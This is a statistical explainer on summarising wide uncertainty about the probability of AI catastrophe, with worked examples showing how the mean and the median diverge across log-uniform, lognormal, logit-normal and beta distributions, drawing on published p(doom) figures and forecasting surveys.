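# Mean and median estimates of AI catastrophe risk when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude

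## What it means to be uncertain about a probability of catastrophe

Nobody can measure the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, and published estimates run from well below 1% to 99.99%. Someone who gives an estimate may also be unsure of it by a factor of ten or more. To summarize that uncertainty in one number, an analyst has to choose a statistic, usually the mean or the median. The choice hardly matters when the uncertainty is narrow, but it matters a great deal when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, because the highest values can then supply nearly all of the mean while barely affecting the median.

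These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that Hubinger was referring to future systems and called the risk from existing models "low". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and senators and investors began discussing "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability of doom.

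Nearly all the figures in that argument were single numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed Elon Musk at around 20% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower bound, consistent with both 11% and 90%. A few people give a range, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 10% to 25%, which Wright cited in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026). Even a range is incomplete unless the person giving it indicates how sure they are that the answer lies inside it.

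Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, came closer to describing the spread. He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) responded by asking what a sensible estimate would look like. In another interview, reported by Fortune, Hinton said the probability of an AI takeover was very likely above 1% and very likely below 99%, then offered 10% to 20% as a "wild guess". The mathematician Timothy Gowers went further in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), declining to argue for any position because he was "far too uncertain". It is coherent to hold a best guess with a very wide range around it, though stating that belief precisely takes some formal tools.

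### Chance in the world and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts separate aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates both with a die. An observer has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three.

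How the die lands is random, but the marks on the unseen faces are already fixed, and the observer doesn't know what they are. So the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on how many unseen faces have one. Turning the die over would show which of these is right but leave the roll exactly as random as before. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that more knowledge can reduce or even eliminate epistemic uncertainty, while randomness never fully goes away.

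If the observer gives each unseen face a one-in-three chance of a star (the proportion among the seen faces), the weights on the four values are 8/27, 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27. Each weight is a credence, or degree of belief. A list of possible values for a probability, with weights that add up to one, is a distribution over a probability. It is also called an epistemic distribution, because the weights express lack of knowledge.

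We can't find the probability of AI catastrophe by examining an object, as we can with a die, so it is less obvious what the inner probabilities are. One workable reading is that each is the probability a reasonable person would give after learning the answer to some open question, such as how hard it is to keep control of systems far more capable than people. Someone who thinks the problem might be easy and might be close to impossible then has a low value and a high value, and gives some credence to each.

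Lohn doubts that a distribution is the right tool here. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to draw on, the uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from randomness, and a distribution imposes a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. The brief proposes reporting two other numbers. "Belief" measures the evidence for an event (1/6 for the star, since one face certainly has one), and "Plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it (4/6, since two faces certainly don't). In this example they are the lowest and highest of the four possible chances, and reporting them involves no claim about how to divide credence among the four. Lohn's objection is fair against anyone who presents invented weights as measurements, but once an analyst has committed to a set of weights, the mean and the median still follow from them.

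### Mean, median and percentile

If the possible values of the risk are $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and their weights are $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the mean is the weighted average

$$w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n.$$

The median, or 50th percentile, is the value with half of the credence below it and half above. Other percentiles are defined the same way, so 95% of the credence lies below the 95th percentile.

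Suppose an analyst considers five values equally credible, each ten times the one before.

| Possible risk | Credence | Contribution to the mean | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1/5 | 0.0002% | 0.009% |
| 0.01% | 1/5 | 0.002% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1/5 | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1/5 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 10% | 1/5 | 2% | 90% |

The median is the middle value, 0.1%. The mean is about 2.2%, which is 22 times the median and higher than four of the five values the analyst thinks possible. Raising the top value from 10% to 20% nearly doubles the mean, to 4.2%, but leaves the median unchanged. Raising the middle value from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the median but increases the mean only from 2.22% to 2.24%. Replacing the lowest value with one in a trillion would not visibly change either statistic.

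The gap between the mean and the median can look odd because people tend to picture this kind of uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors. On that scale, the five values are evenly spaced and the median is in the centre. On an ordinary scale from 0% to 10%, four of the values fall in the first tenth and the fifth is at the far end. The mean is an average on the ordinary scale, so the one high value raises it well above the median.

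Writers often call such a distribution "heavy-tailed". Strictly, the term describes quantities with no upper limit, whose extreme values become rare so slowly that the mean is sometimes infinite. A probability can't exceed 1, so its mean is always finite. The term applies here only in the loose sense that rare high values contribute most of the mean, with one fifth of the credence contributing 90% of it.

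The ceiling of 1 on a probability constrains the mean only loosely. If the median is $m$, half of the credence lies at or below $m$ and the other half can lie anywhere up to 1, so the mean is at most $(m+1)/2$. Likewise, half of the credence lies at or above $m$ and the rest can't fall below zero, so the mean is at least $m/2$. A median of 0.1% therefore allows any mean from 0.05% to just over 50%, a range spanning a factor of about a thousand.

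### Why a single bet needs only the mean

A probability of a probability sounds like something that could go on for ever, with doubts about the doubts. For one event it reduces to a single number. Imagine 500,000 cases, divided equally among the five risks in the table. In the 100,000 cases where the risk is 0.001%, one catastrophe occurs on average. The other groups have 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The total is 11,111 out of 500,000, or about 2.2%. In symbols, for an event $E$,

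$$P(E) = \sum_i w_i \, P(E \mid \text{the risk is } p_i) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i,$$

and the right-hand side is the mean. The die works the same way: its four chances, with the weights above, average to exactly 1/3.

So an analyst with those five values who prices a ticket paying 1,000 dollars if the event happens should call 22 dollars fair. Pricing it by the median would give 1 dollar, and a seller at that price would expect to lose 21 dollars a ticket. (Nobody could collect on human extinction, but the price still expresses the degree of belief.)

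The reduction also explains how one figure can describe very different states of mind. An analyst who is certain that the risk is exactly 10% and another who gives 10% credence to certain doom and 90% to no risk should accept the same odds on a single bet, although their medians are 10% and zero. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described a 10% p(doom), as people use it inside AI labs, as potential shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". A mean of 10% can reflect that uncertainty, but a listener cannot recover it from the number. In a similar example from Lohn, a stated probability of 25% is compatible with both complete confidence about the evidence on each side and almost total ignorance.

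All of this holds for one event. Suppose instead that two ventures share the same unknown risk from the table, and each succeeds or fails independently once that risk is fixed. The chance that both end in catastrophe is the average of the squared risks, about 0.20%. Squaring the mean gives 0.05%, a quarter of the correct figure, because it ignores that a first catastrophe would be strong evidence that the true risk is the high one. The whole distribution also matters when we can learn more about the risk. Paying to turn the die over makes sense only because the four possible chances differ. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether the mean, which gives the fair price of a ticket, is also the right basis for a decision about AI.

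### One person's uncertainty and disagreement between people

The five values in the table came from one analyst. If they had come from five analysts, each quite sure of a different value, they would represent disagreement among the analysts without any personal uncertainty.

The spread of estimates in a survey doesn't measure how uncertain each respondent is. If five analysts all hold the full distribution from the table and each reports its mean, they agree exactly on 2.2%. If each reports the median, they agree exactly on 0.1%. The measured spread is zero in both cases, although each analyst is unsure by a factor of 10,000. A narrow range of answers is therefore weak evidence that anybody knows much, and a wide range doesn't show that any individual feels unsure.

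*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a repeated survey of forecasts about AI, found that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each accounted for roughly half of the total variation. That result pools all the panel's questions, so the split for catastrophe could be different. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting individual uncertainty and disagreement side by side. In its example, about when machines could do every human task or occupation, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048, while the middle half of the experts range from 1% to 60%.

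Answers also vary with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 survey of AI researchers, found substantial framing effects of this kind. Such variation doesn't reflect considered doubt or considered disagreement.

### Catastrophe, extinction and disempowerment

Published estimates differ partly because people are estimating different events. In forecasting work, catastrophe often means the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which presents the expert panel's 2026 forecasts, uses nearly that definition and counts deaths over a five-year period. Extinction means everyone dies. Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses control of its future for good, whether or not many people die. The institute asks about disempowerment separately in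 its Automated AI Risk Outlook, a set of forecasts by AI models that it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

Extinction within five years would also count as a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe for the same cause and deadline. Disempowerment has no fixed place in that ordering, because a person could consistently think it likely and mass death unlikely. A p(doom) that includes disempowerment may far exceed the same person's figure for extinction.

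*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) set a much lower bar for catastrophe, at more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Its experts gave most of the 24 risks in the study at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. The effect of the definition is easiest to see within a single panel. The institute's median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the chance of a catastrophe in the 10% sense by the same year at 2%.

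The September debate mixed these events. Hubinger wrote of killing all humans. Samuel Marks, a colleague at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, warned of an irreversible loss of control in which "most people could die". Amodei's 25% has changed meaning as others have repeated it. Axios reported it as the chance that things go "really, really badly", and the Forecasting Research Institute cites it as a chance of human extinction.

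The choice of event also affects how much people appear to disagree. Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.1% and "concerned" forecasters put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which also compared sceptics with concerned forecasters, found that they disagreed less when the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction or collapse, such as a large fall in human well-being.

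## Log-uniform uncertainty and why its mean lies near the top of the range

The earlier example spread an analyst's credence over five values, from 0.001% to 10%, but real beliefs about a risk don't have gaps between values. Spreading the credence evenly across the whole range on a logarithmic scale produces a log-uniform distribution, which gives every factor of ten between its lower and upper bounds the same weight. The median stays at 0.1%. The mean falls from 2.2% to 1.1%, because a fifth of the credence is no longer at exactly 10%, but it is still 11 times the median.

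### Deriving the median and the mean

Call the bounds $a$ and $b$, with $0 < a < b \le 1$. Equal weight for equal factors means that the credence between two values depends only on their ratio. The whole range has to hold a credence of 1, so the credence between $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$\frac{\ln(p_2/p_1)}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

A log-uniform distribution from one in a million to 100% spans six factors of ten and puts a sixth of the credence in each.

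The median $m$ has half the credence on each side, so the factor from $a$ up to $m$ equals the factor from $m$ up to $b$. That gives $m/a = b/m$, or $m = \sqrt{ab}$.

The mean takes one more step, because it needs the density, which is the credence per unit of probability near a given value. A short interval from $p$ to $p + dp$ holds a credence of $\ln(1 + dp/p)/\ln(b/a)$. For small $dp$ this is $dp/(p \ln(b/a))$, so the density is $1/(p \ln(b/a))$. Multiplying each value by its density and adding up gives

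$$\int_a^b p \cdot \frac{1}{p \ln(b/a)} \, dp = \frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

The two $p$'s cancel, so every percentage point between $a$ and $b$ contributes the same amount to the mean. When the risk is ten times as high, the credence per percentage point is a tenth as large, but it is multiplied by a risk ten times as large. The interval from 10% to 100% is 90 percentage points wide and the interval from 1% to 10% is 9, so the higher interval contributes ten times as much to the mean, although both contain the same credence.

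| Range | Factors of ten | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median | Percentile of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 10% | 3 | 0.32% | 1.4% | 4.6 | 72nd |
| 0.0001% to 10% | 5 | 0.032% | 0.87% | 27 | 79th |
| 0.0001% to 100% | 6 | 0.1% | 7.2% | 72 | 81st |

With the widest range, risks between 10% and 100% have a sixth of the credence but account for 90% of the mean. Risks above 50% account for half of the mean, with only 5% of the credence. The lower half of the distribution, below 0.1%, contributes about a thousandth of the mean.

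The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly as the range widens. When the range spans a factor of 10, the mean is only 24% above the median, a difference that would change few decisions. The mean is about twice the median when the range spans a factor of 100, and 11 times the median when it spans a factor of 10,000.

The mean lies near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale. When $a$ is far below $b$, the mean is very close to $b/\ln(b/a)$, so it is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about $\ln(b/a)$. For the three ranges in the table, that factor is roughly 7, 12 and 14. The mean is therefore about one order of magnitude below the top in every case, while the median is one and a half, two and a half and three orders below. On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, however, a mean of 7.2% is close to the bottom.

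Between 19% and 28% of the credence lies above the mean in these examples, so an analyst who reports the mean isn't reporting a worst case. The mean's percentile is roughly $1 - \ln(\ln(b/a))/\ln(b/a)$, which rises slowly as $b/a$ grows. It would reach only about the 98th percentile for a range of 100 orders of magnitude.

### What each bound does

Lowering the bottom of a range from one in a million to one in 100 million, while keeping the top at 10%, cuts the median by a factor of ten, from 0.032% to 0.0032%, but cuts the mean by only 29%, from 0.87% to 0.62%. The two added factors of ten contribute almost nothing to the mean directly, but they lower it by taking credence from higher values. Each factor of ten used to hold a fifth of the credence and now holds a seventh, so the mean shrinks to about five sevenths of what it was. Halving the original mean would require doubling the number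 of factors of ten from five to ten, which would put the lower bound at one in 100 billion and divide the original median by 316.

If the bottom of the range stays at one in a million and the top rises from 10% to 100%, the mean rises from 0.87% to 7.2%, a factor of about eight. The increase is less than tenfold because the highest order of magnitude in the range now holds a sixth of the credence instead of a fifth. The median roughly triples.

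So two analysts who disagree about whether the risk could be lower than one in a million will report very different medians but fairly similar means. If they disagree about whether it could be higher than 10%, their means will differ widely. Setting the upper bound at 10% rules out a risk as high as Musk's 20%, which is a strong claim for someone who professes to know almost nothing.

The mean also depends on whether the stated range is meant to cover all of the analyst's credence. If an analyst gives "0.01% to 10%" as a 90% range, with 5% of the credence below it and 5% above, a log-uniform distribution with those percentiles runs from about 0.007% to 15%. The median is still 0.32%, but the mean is 1.9%, a third higher than the 1.4% in the table.

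### When equal weight per factor of ten is a fair statement of ignorance

The obvious alternative, spreading credence evenly over the probabilities themselves, is hard to defend for small risks, because an even spread from 0% to 10% puts 90% of the credence above 1%. The statistics text *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* notes that, for rates of rare events, a uniform prior (a distribution held before seeing the evidence) favours the high orders of magnitude, and that indifference between orders of magnitude leads to a density proportional to $1/r$ for a rate $r$. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) makes a similar argument about the chance that a surviving civilisation reaches a very good future. It finds an even spread overconfident because a probability below one in 10,000 would be about a thousand times less credible than one between 45% and 55%.

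The physics paper *Quantified naturalness from Bayesian statistics* (2012) sets out a more formal argument. If beliefs about a quantity shouldn't depend on its units, the probability density has to be proportional to one over the quantity. This works for a rate of catastrophe, which can be measured per year or per century, but a probability has no units and cannot exceed 1. The argument still applies to small risks, where probability is nearly the rate multiplied by time, but it fails for large ones.

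The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a test for ignorance about how much work a problem will take. Someone is ignorant of the order of magnitude if no single factor of ten holds more than about 30% of their credence. A log-uniform distribution must span more than three factors of ten to pass, so the range from 0.01% to 10% just fails, with a third of the credence in each factor of ten. The paper treats the log-uniform distribution as a rough approximation to a smooth curve. In its illustration, the approximation is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range, but the paper warns that it can fail where there are known limits at either end. This accuracy in the middle is reassuring for estimates of the median but not of the mean, which depends on the top of the range, where the approximation is least reliable.

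Some of the best-known log-uniform distributions are in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, where Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) used them for six of the seven factors in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Some of their bounds have a physical justification. For example, they capped the lifetime of a civilisation at ten billion years because the galaxy hasn't existed long enough for a longer lifetime to raise the count. Other bounds are closer to convention. For the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable, they took a range of 1% to 100% from published estimates but acknowledged that there are "no clear arguments" for it.

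Applying the formulas to the lifetime shows that the mean depends heavily on the upper limit, even when there are reasons for choosing it. For a range of 100 years to ten billion years, the median is one million years and the mean is about 540 million. Sandberg and colleagues put the upper limit at one to ten billion years in their discussion. With a limit of one billion, the mean falls to 62 million and the median to about 320,000. They could tolerate this because their main question was how much credence falls on a nearly empty galaxy, which depends on the low end of the distribution. They also report that replacing log-uniform distributions with lognormal ones does not change their conclusion that the absence of visible aliens mainly suggests life is rare. An estimate of the mean risk from AI depends on the high end, so it can't be assumed to be as robust.

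Moderate changes to the lower bound of a log-uniform distribution have little effect on its mean, but an extreme enough bound can make the mean tiny. The physicist Max Tegmark proposed a log-uniform prior for the chance that intelligent life arises on a planet, without specifying a lower bound. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, tried a bound of one in $10^{10^{122}}$, derived from the number of possible configurations of the observable universe. Almost all of the credence then lies on extremely small values, and the prior chance of aliens within the observable universe is about one in $10^{122}$. No realistic observation could change the mind of someone who started with that prior. Lacki instead treated the number of conditions that intelligence requires as unknown, and spread credence evenly over that number's order of magnitude. Nobody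 would choose a lower bound that extreme for AI risk.

Near the top of the scale, it matters whether credence is spread over probabilities or odds. Forethought spreads it over orders of magnitude in the odds, $p/(1-p)$. For small risks the two are nearly the same, but near certainty they diverge. Going from 50% to 99.99% roughly doubles the probability but multiplies the odds by about 10,000. Suppose an analyst takes one in a million as the lower bound and Yampolskiy's 99.99% as the upper. Spreading credence evenly over the logarithm of the probability gives a median of 0.1% and a mean of 7.2%. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the odds gives a median of 9% and a mean of 40%. Either choice could be described as ignorance, but the odds version makes sense for someone who finds near-certain doom as credible as near-certain safety, which is a substantive view about AI. Forethought didn't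 keep to a symmetrical distribution for its own question and settled on one with most of its weight very close to zero.

Annan and Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, argue that no prior can represent true ignorance, because any prior assigns a definite probability to every claim. They were criticising the use of uniform priors on the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. A uniform prior from 0 to 20 degrees implies a 70% chance of more than 6 degrees before anyone looks at the data, and the results depend strongly on an upper bound that nobody had justified. The same objection applies to log-uniform priors. A log-uniform prior from one in a million to 100% implies a 5% chance that the risk exceeds 50%, and an analyst who uses it should be willing to defend that number.

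One defence of an arbitrary prior is that it matters less for comparisons. *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (2018), a study of how readily life arises from non-living matter, uses a log-uniform prior even though earlier work had shown that the choice of prior strongly affects the answer. The goal was to find how much new information would shift the estimate, not to determine its absolute value. People who quote a p(doom) want the absolute value, so they can't use this defence.

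Annan and Hargreaves recommend trying a range of reasonable priors when confidence in any one of them is low. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses reference classes, or groups of comparable cases, to arrive at priors between one in 10,000 and one in six for human extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). A log-uniform distribution between those values has a median of 0.41% and a mean of 2.2%. Lowering the bottom to one in a million reduces the median to 0.04% and the mean to 1.4%. Keeping the bottom at one in 10,000 and raising the top to 100% increases the median to 1% and the mean to 11%. Evidence on whether risks above one in six can be excluded is therefore the most useful for estimating the mean. Freitas Groff writes that most reference classes do not support greater-than-even odds of doom, but this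 does not exclude such odds.

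## Lognormal uncertainty and the limit at a probability of one

A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. On that scale, credence is densest at the median and falls equally for equal factors above and below it. Credence never reaches zero, whereas a log-uniform distribution stops at its two bounds.

Engineers often use the lognormal distribution to express uncertainty about how often a part will fail. In the NASA paper *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring call it a good choice for failure rates because it allows only positive values and has a long upper tail. But a probability, unlike a failure rate, cannot exceed one, so using a lognormal for a probability causes problems when the uncertainty is wide.

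### From a stated range to a mean

Few people could say what their sigma is, but many can give a range that they are 90% sure of. On a normal curve the 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, so they are 3.29 standard deviations apart. On the logarithmic scale the distance between them is $\ln R$, where $R$ is the 95th percentile divided by the 5th. So

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln R}{3.29},$$

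and the median $m$ is the square root of the two percentiles multiplied together. Britton and colleagues work with an "error factor", which is the square root of $R$. Multiplying the median by it gives the 95th percentile, and dividing gives the 5th.

To find the mean, write $x = \ln p$ and $\mu = \ln m$. The credence at $x$ is proportional to $e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$, and the mean weights each value by the risk itself, $e^x$. Completing the square gives

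$$e^x \, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2} \, e^{-(x-\mu-\sigma^2)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The last factor is the original bell curve moved up the scale by $\sigma^2$. Moving a curve doesn't change the area under it, so the mean is the constant in front,

$$\text{mean} = m \, e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

On the logarithmic scale, the mean is $\sigma^2/2$ above the median, or $\sigma/2$ standard deviations. The mean's percentile is therefore $\Phi(\sigma/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative curve, which gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations.

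The moved curve also shows which risks the mean comes from. The share supplied by risks above some value $c$ is the part of the moved curve that lies beyond $\ln c$, or

$$\text{share above } c = \Phi(\sigma - z), \qquad z = \frac{\ln(c/m)}{\sigma},$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which $c$ exceeds the median. Take a median of 0.01% and an $R$ of 1,000, so that sigma is 2.1 and the mean is 0.09%. A risk of 1% is 2.19 standard deviations above the median. Only 1.4% of the credence lies higher than that, but it supplies $\Phi(-0.09)$, or 46%, of the mean.

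| R | Sigma | Mean divided by median | Percentile of the mean | Share of the mean from the top 5% of credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 64th | 17% |
| 100 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76th | 40% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 9.1 | 85th | 68% |
| 10,000 | 2.80 | 50 | 92nd | 88% |
| 100,000 | 3.50 | 457 | 96th | 97% |

Because sigma is squared in the formula, doubling the number of orders of magnitude in the range raises the ratio of mean to median to its fourth power. The ratio is 2.7 when $R$ is 100 and 50 when $R$ is 10,000. For a log-uniform distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles, the ratio is only 16 when $R$ is 10,000.

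The formula's mean exceeds the 95th percentile, which is the top of the analyst's 90% range, when $\sigma/2 > 1.645$, or $\sigma > 3.29$. Since $\ln R = 3.29\sigma$, this happens when $R$ is greater than $e^{3.29^2}$, or about 50,000.

These figures can change a lot if a stated 90% range holds less than 90% of the credence. Britton and colleagues warn that experts asked for their 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give something closer to their 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. If so, the divisor should be 1.35, not 3.29. For a stated range spanning a factor of 100, sigma would then be 3.4 instead of 1.4, and the formula would put the mean at 340 times the median instead of 2.7 times.

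The other is whether the analyst's central number is a median or a mean. Suppose someone says "one in 10,000, give or take a factor of 30", meaning an $R$ of about 1,000. If one in 10,000 is the median, the mean is about nine in 10,000. If it is the mean, the median is about one in 90,000. Britton and colleagues give the example of a part whose manufacturer reports 50 failures per million hours. With an error factor of 9, reading the 50 as a median gives a mean of 122, and reading it as a mean gives a median of 20. In a hypothetical choice between an established design and a new one with a backup, which design looked safer depended on the reading. The usual practice in aerospace is to hold the mean fixed while widening the uncertainty, which shifts most of the distribution towards lower risks. Britton and colleagues recommend holding the median fixed by default, so that more uncertainty raises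 the mean.

### When the formula counts impossible risks

The derivation does not cap probabilities at 1. This is harmless for small risks and moderate uncertainty, but the moved curve is centred $\sigma^2$ above the median on the log scale, so half of the mean always comes from values above $m e^{\sigma^2}$. When $R$ is 1,000, that value is 82 times the median, so more than half of the calculated mean comes from probabilities above 1 once the median exceeds 1.2%. When $R$ is 10,000, it is about 2,500 times the median, and the same happens once the median exceeds 0.04%.

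The formula can give a plausible mean even when most of it comes from impossible values. Suppose an analyst's 90% range is 0.001% to 10%, with a median of 0.1%. The formula gives a mean of 5%. Setting $c$ to 1 in the share formula shows that 63% of that mean comes from "probabilities" above 100%, which hold just 0.7% of the credence. Dropping them and scaling up the remaining credence to total 100% reduces the mean to 1.9%.

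With wider ranges, a lognormal can have a mean above 100%, which is impossible for a probability. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, collected estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Leaving out the few forecasts of exactly zero, the 5th percentile was 0.0000945% and the 95th was 37%. These percentiles measure disagreement between forecasters, but an observer who found every forecaster equally credible would have the same spread in their own uncertainty. The ratio between the percentiles is about 390,000, so a lognormal through the two points has a sigma of 3.91 and a median of 0.059%. Its mean is about 2,100 times higher than the median, at 126%.

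Only 2.9% of this lognormal's credence lies above a probability of 1, but that portion accounts for 98% of the mean. Cutting the distribution off at 1 leaves a mean of 2.8%. A log-uniform distribution from 0.0000945% to 37% has a mean of 2.9%, which appears to confirm the 2.8% figure.

The agreement is partly luck, though, because each calculation lowers the top of the distribution. The log-uniform distribution gives no credence to values above 37%, where 5% of the forecasts lay. Cutting off the lognormal at 1 removes its highest 2.9%, and spreading that credence over the remaining values lowers the 95th percentile from 37% to about 16%. A simulation that caps impossible draws at 1, instead of discarding them, gives a mean of 5.6%, twice as high. An analyst who reports a "lognormal limited to 1" should therefore say whether they discarded or capped the draws above 1.

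### Distributions that respect the limit

The cleaner approach is to choose a distribution whose values can't exceed 1 and fit it to the same stated percentiles. Three distributions are common candidates.

A truncated lognormal keeps the bell curve up to 1 and has nothing beyond. If $z_1$ is the number of standard deviations from the median of the uncut curve up to a probability of 1, its mean is

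$$m \, e^{\sigma^2/2} \cdot \frac{\Phi(z_1 - \sigma)}{\Phi(z_1)}.$$

The numerator includes only the part of the mean that comes from probabilities no greater than one, and dividing by the denominator rescales the remaining credence to total one. To preserve the original percentiles, the analyst has to adjust $m$ and sigma until the truncated distribution matches them.

A logit-normal distribution is a bell curve over the log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. For small risks it is almost the same as a lognormal, but it always stays below 1, so it doesn't need to be cut off there. Its median is easy to calculate, but its mean is an integral with no simple closed form. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, tested an exact series for the mean and found that in one case with very narrow uncertainty, the computer's arithmetic failed before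 the sum got near the right answer. They developed a faster approximation for statistical software, which has to run the calculation many times. For a single risk estimate, ordinary numerical integration is enough.

The beta distribution has a density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control its shape, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Like the logit-normal, it can't go above 1. A ceiling at 1 can also limit how far experts appear to disagree. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found that their experts' estimates varied far more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for probabilities. The ceiling may account for some of that difference.

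The table shows all three distributions, plus a log-uniform one for comparison, each fitted to two 90% ranges. The first two columns of results use the tournament's percentiles, and the last uses the range from 0.001% to 10%. The log-uniform bounds lie slightly outside each range, so that 5% of the credence falls beyond each end.

| Distribution | Tournament range: median | Tournament range: mean | 0.001% to 10%: mean |
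|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0.059% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Truncated lognormal, refitted | 0.15% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Logit-normal | 0.074% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Beta | 1.5% | 7.6% | 2.3% |

All four means for the tournament range are around twice the 2.8% that came from cutting the lognormal. They are also fairly close together, while the medians differ by a factor of 25. So for this range the median depends heavily on the choice of distribution, even though it is usually thought of as the robust statistic.

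The 95th percentile of 37% constrains the mean because it is already close to the maximum of 100%. The top 5% of the credence must lie between those two values, so it contributes between 1.85 and 5 percentage points to the mean, whatever its shape. The median is much less constrained, since the nearest stated percentiles are hundreds of times smaller and hundreds of times larger. On a logarithmic scale, the beta distribution peaks near 11% and declines slowly towards zero, so it can match the very low 5th percentile and still have a median of 1.5%. Someone who believed the median was 0.06% would have to reject that fit, even though it matches both ends of the range.

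The choice of distribution affects the mean more when the whole range lies far below 1. For a range of 0.0001% to 1%, a log-uniform distribution gives a mean of 0.16% and a truncated lognormal gives 0.35%, because the top 5% of the lognormal can now lie anywhere from 1% to 100%.

The percentiles also allow a wider range of means than the four familiar shapes suggest. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) points out that infinitely many distributions fit an expert's median and quartiles. The three it compares have widely different tails, and telling them apart takes further judgements from the expert, such as a 90th percentile. For the tournament's two percentiles, the lowest possible mean is 1.85%, with the top 5% of the credence at exactly 37% and nearly everything else close to zero. The highest is about 38%, with the top 5% at certain extinction and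 the middle 90% just under 37%. Adding a median of 0.059% cuts the maximum to 22%. These extremes aren't reasonable beliefs, but the two percentiles don't rule them out, so the four means are close partly because all four shapes are smooth.

### How the gap changes as the median rises

The upper limit of one matters more as the median approaches it. The next table uses a logit-normal distribution in which the odds at the 95th percentile are 1,000 times the odds at the 5th in every row.

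| Median | 90% range | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003% to 3.1% | 0.74% | 7.4 |
| 1% | 0.03% to 24% | 4.8% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.35% to 78% | 21% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 1.3% to 93% | 38% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1% to 97% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22% to 99.6% | 79% | 0.88 |

The lognormal formula would put the mean 9.1 times above the median on every row. The logit-normal ratio starts near that figure and falls steadily as the median rises, because a risk of 10% can't be 100 times higher. The gap between the mean and the median is under one percentage point for a median of 0.1%, reaches 11 points for a median of 10%, and then shrinks to zero at 50%.

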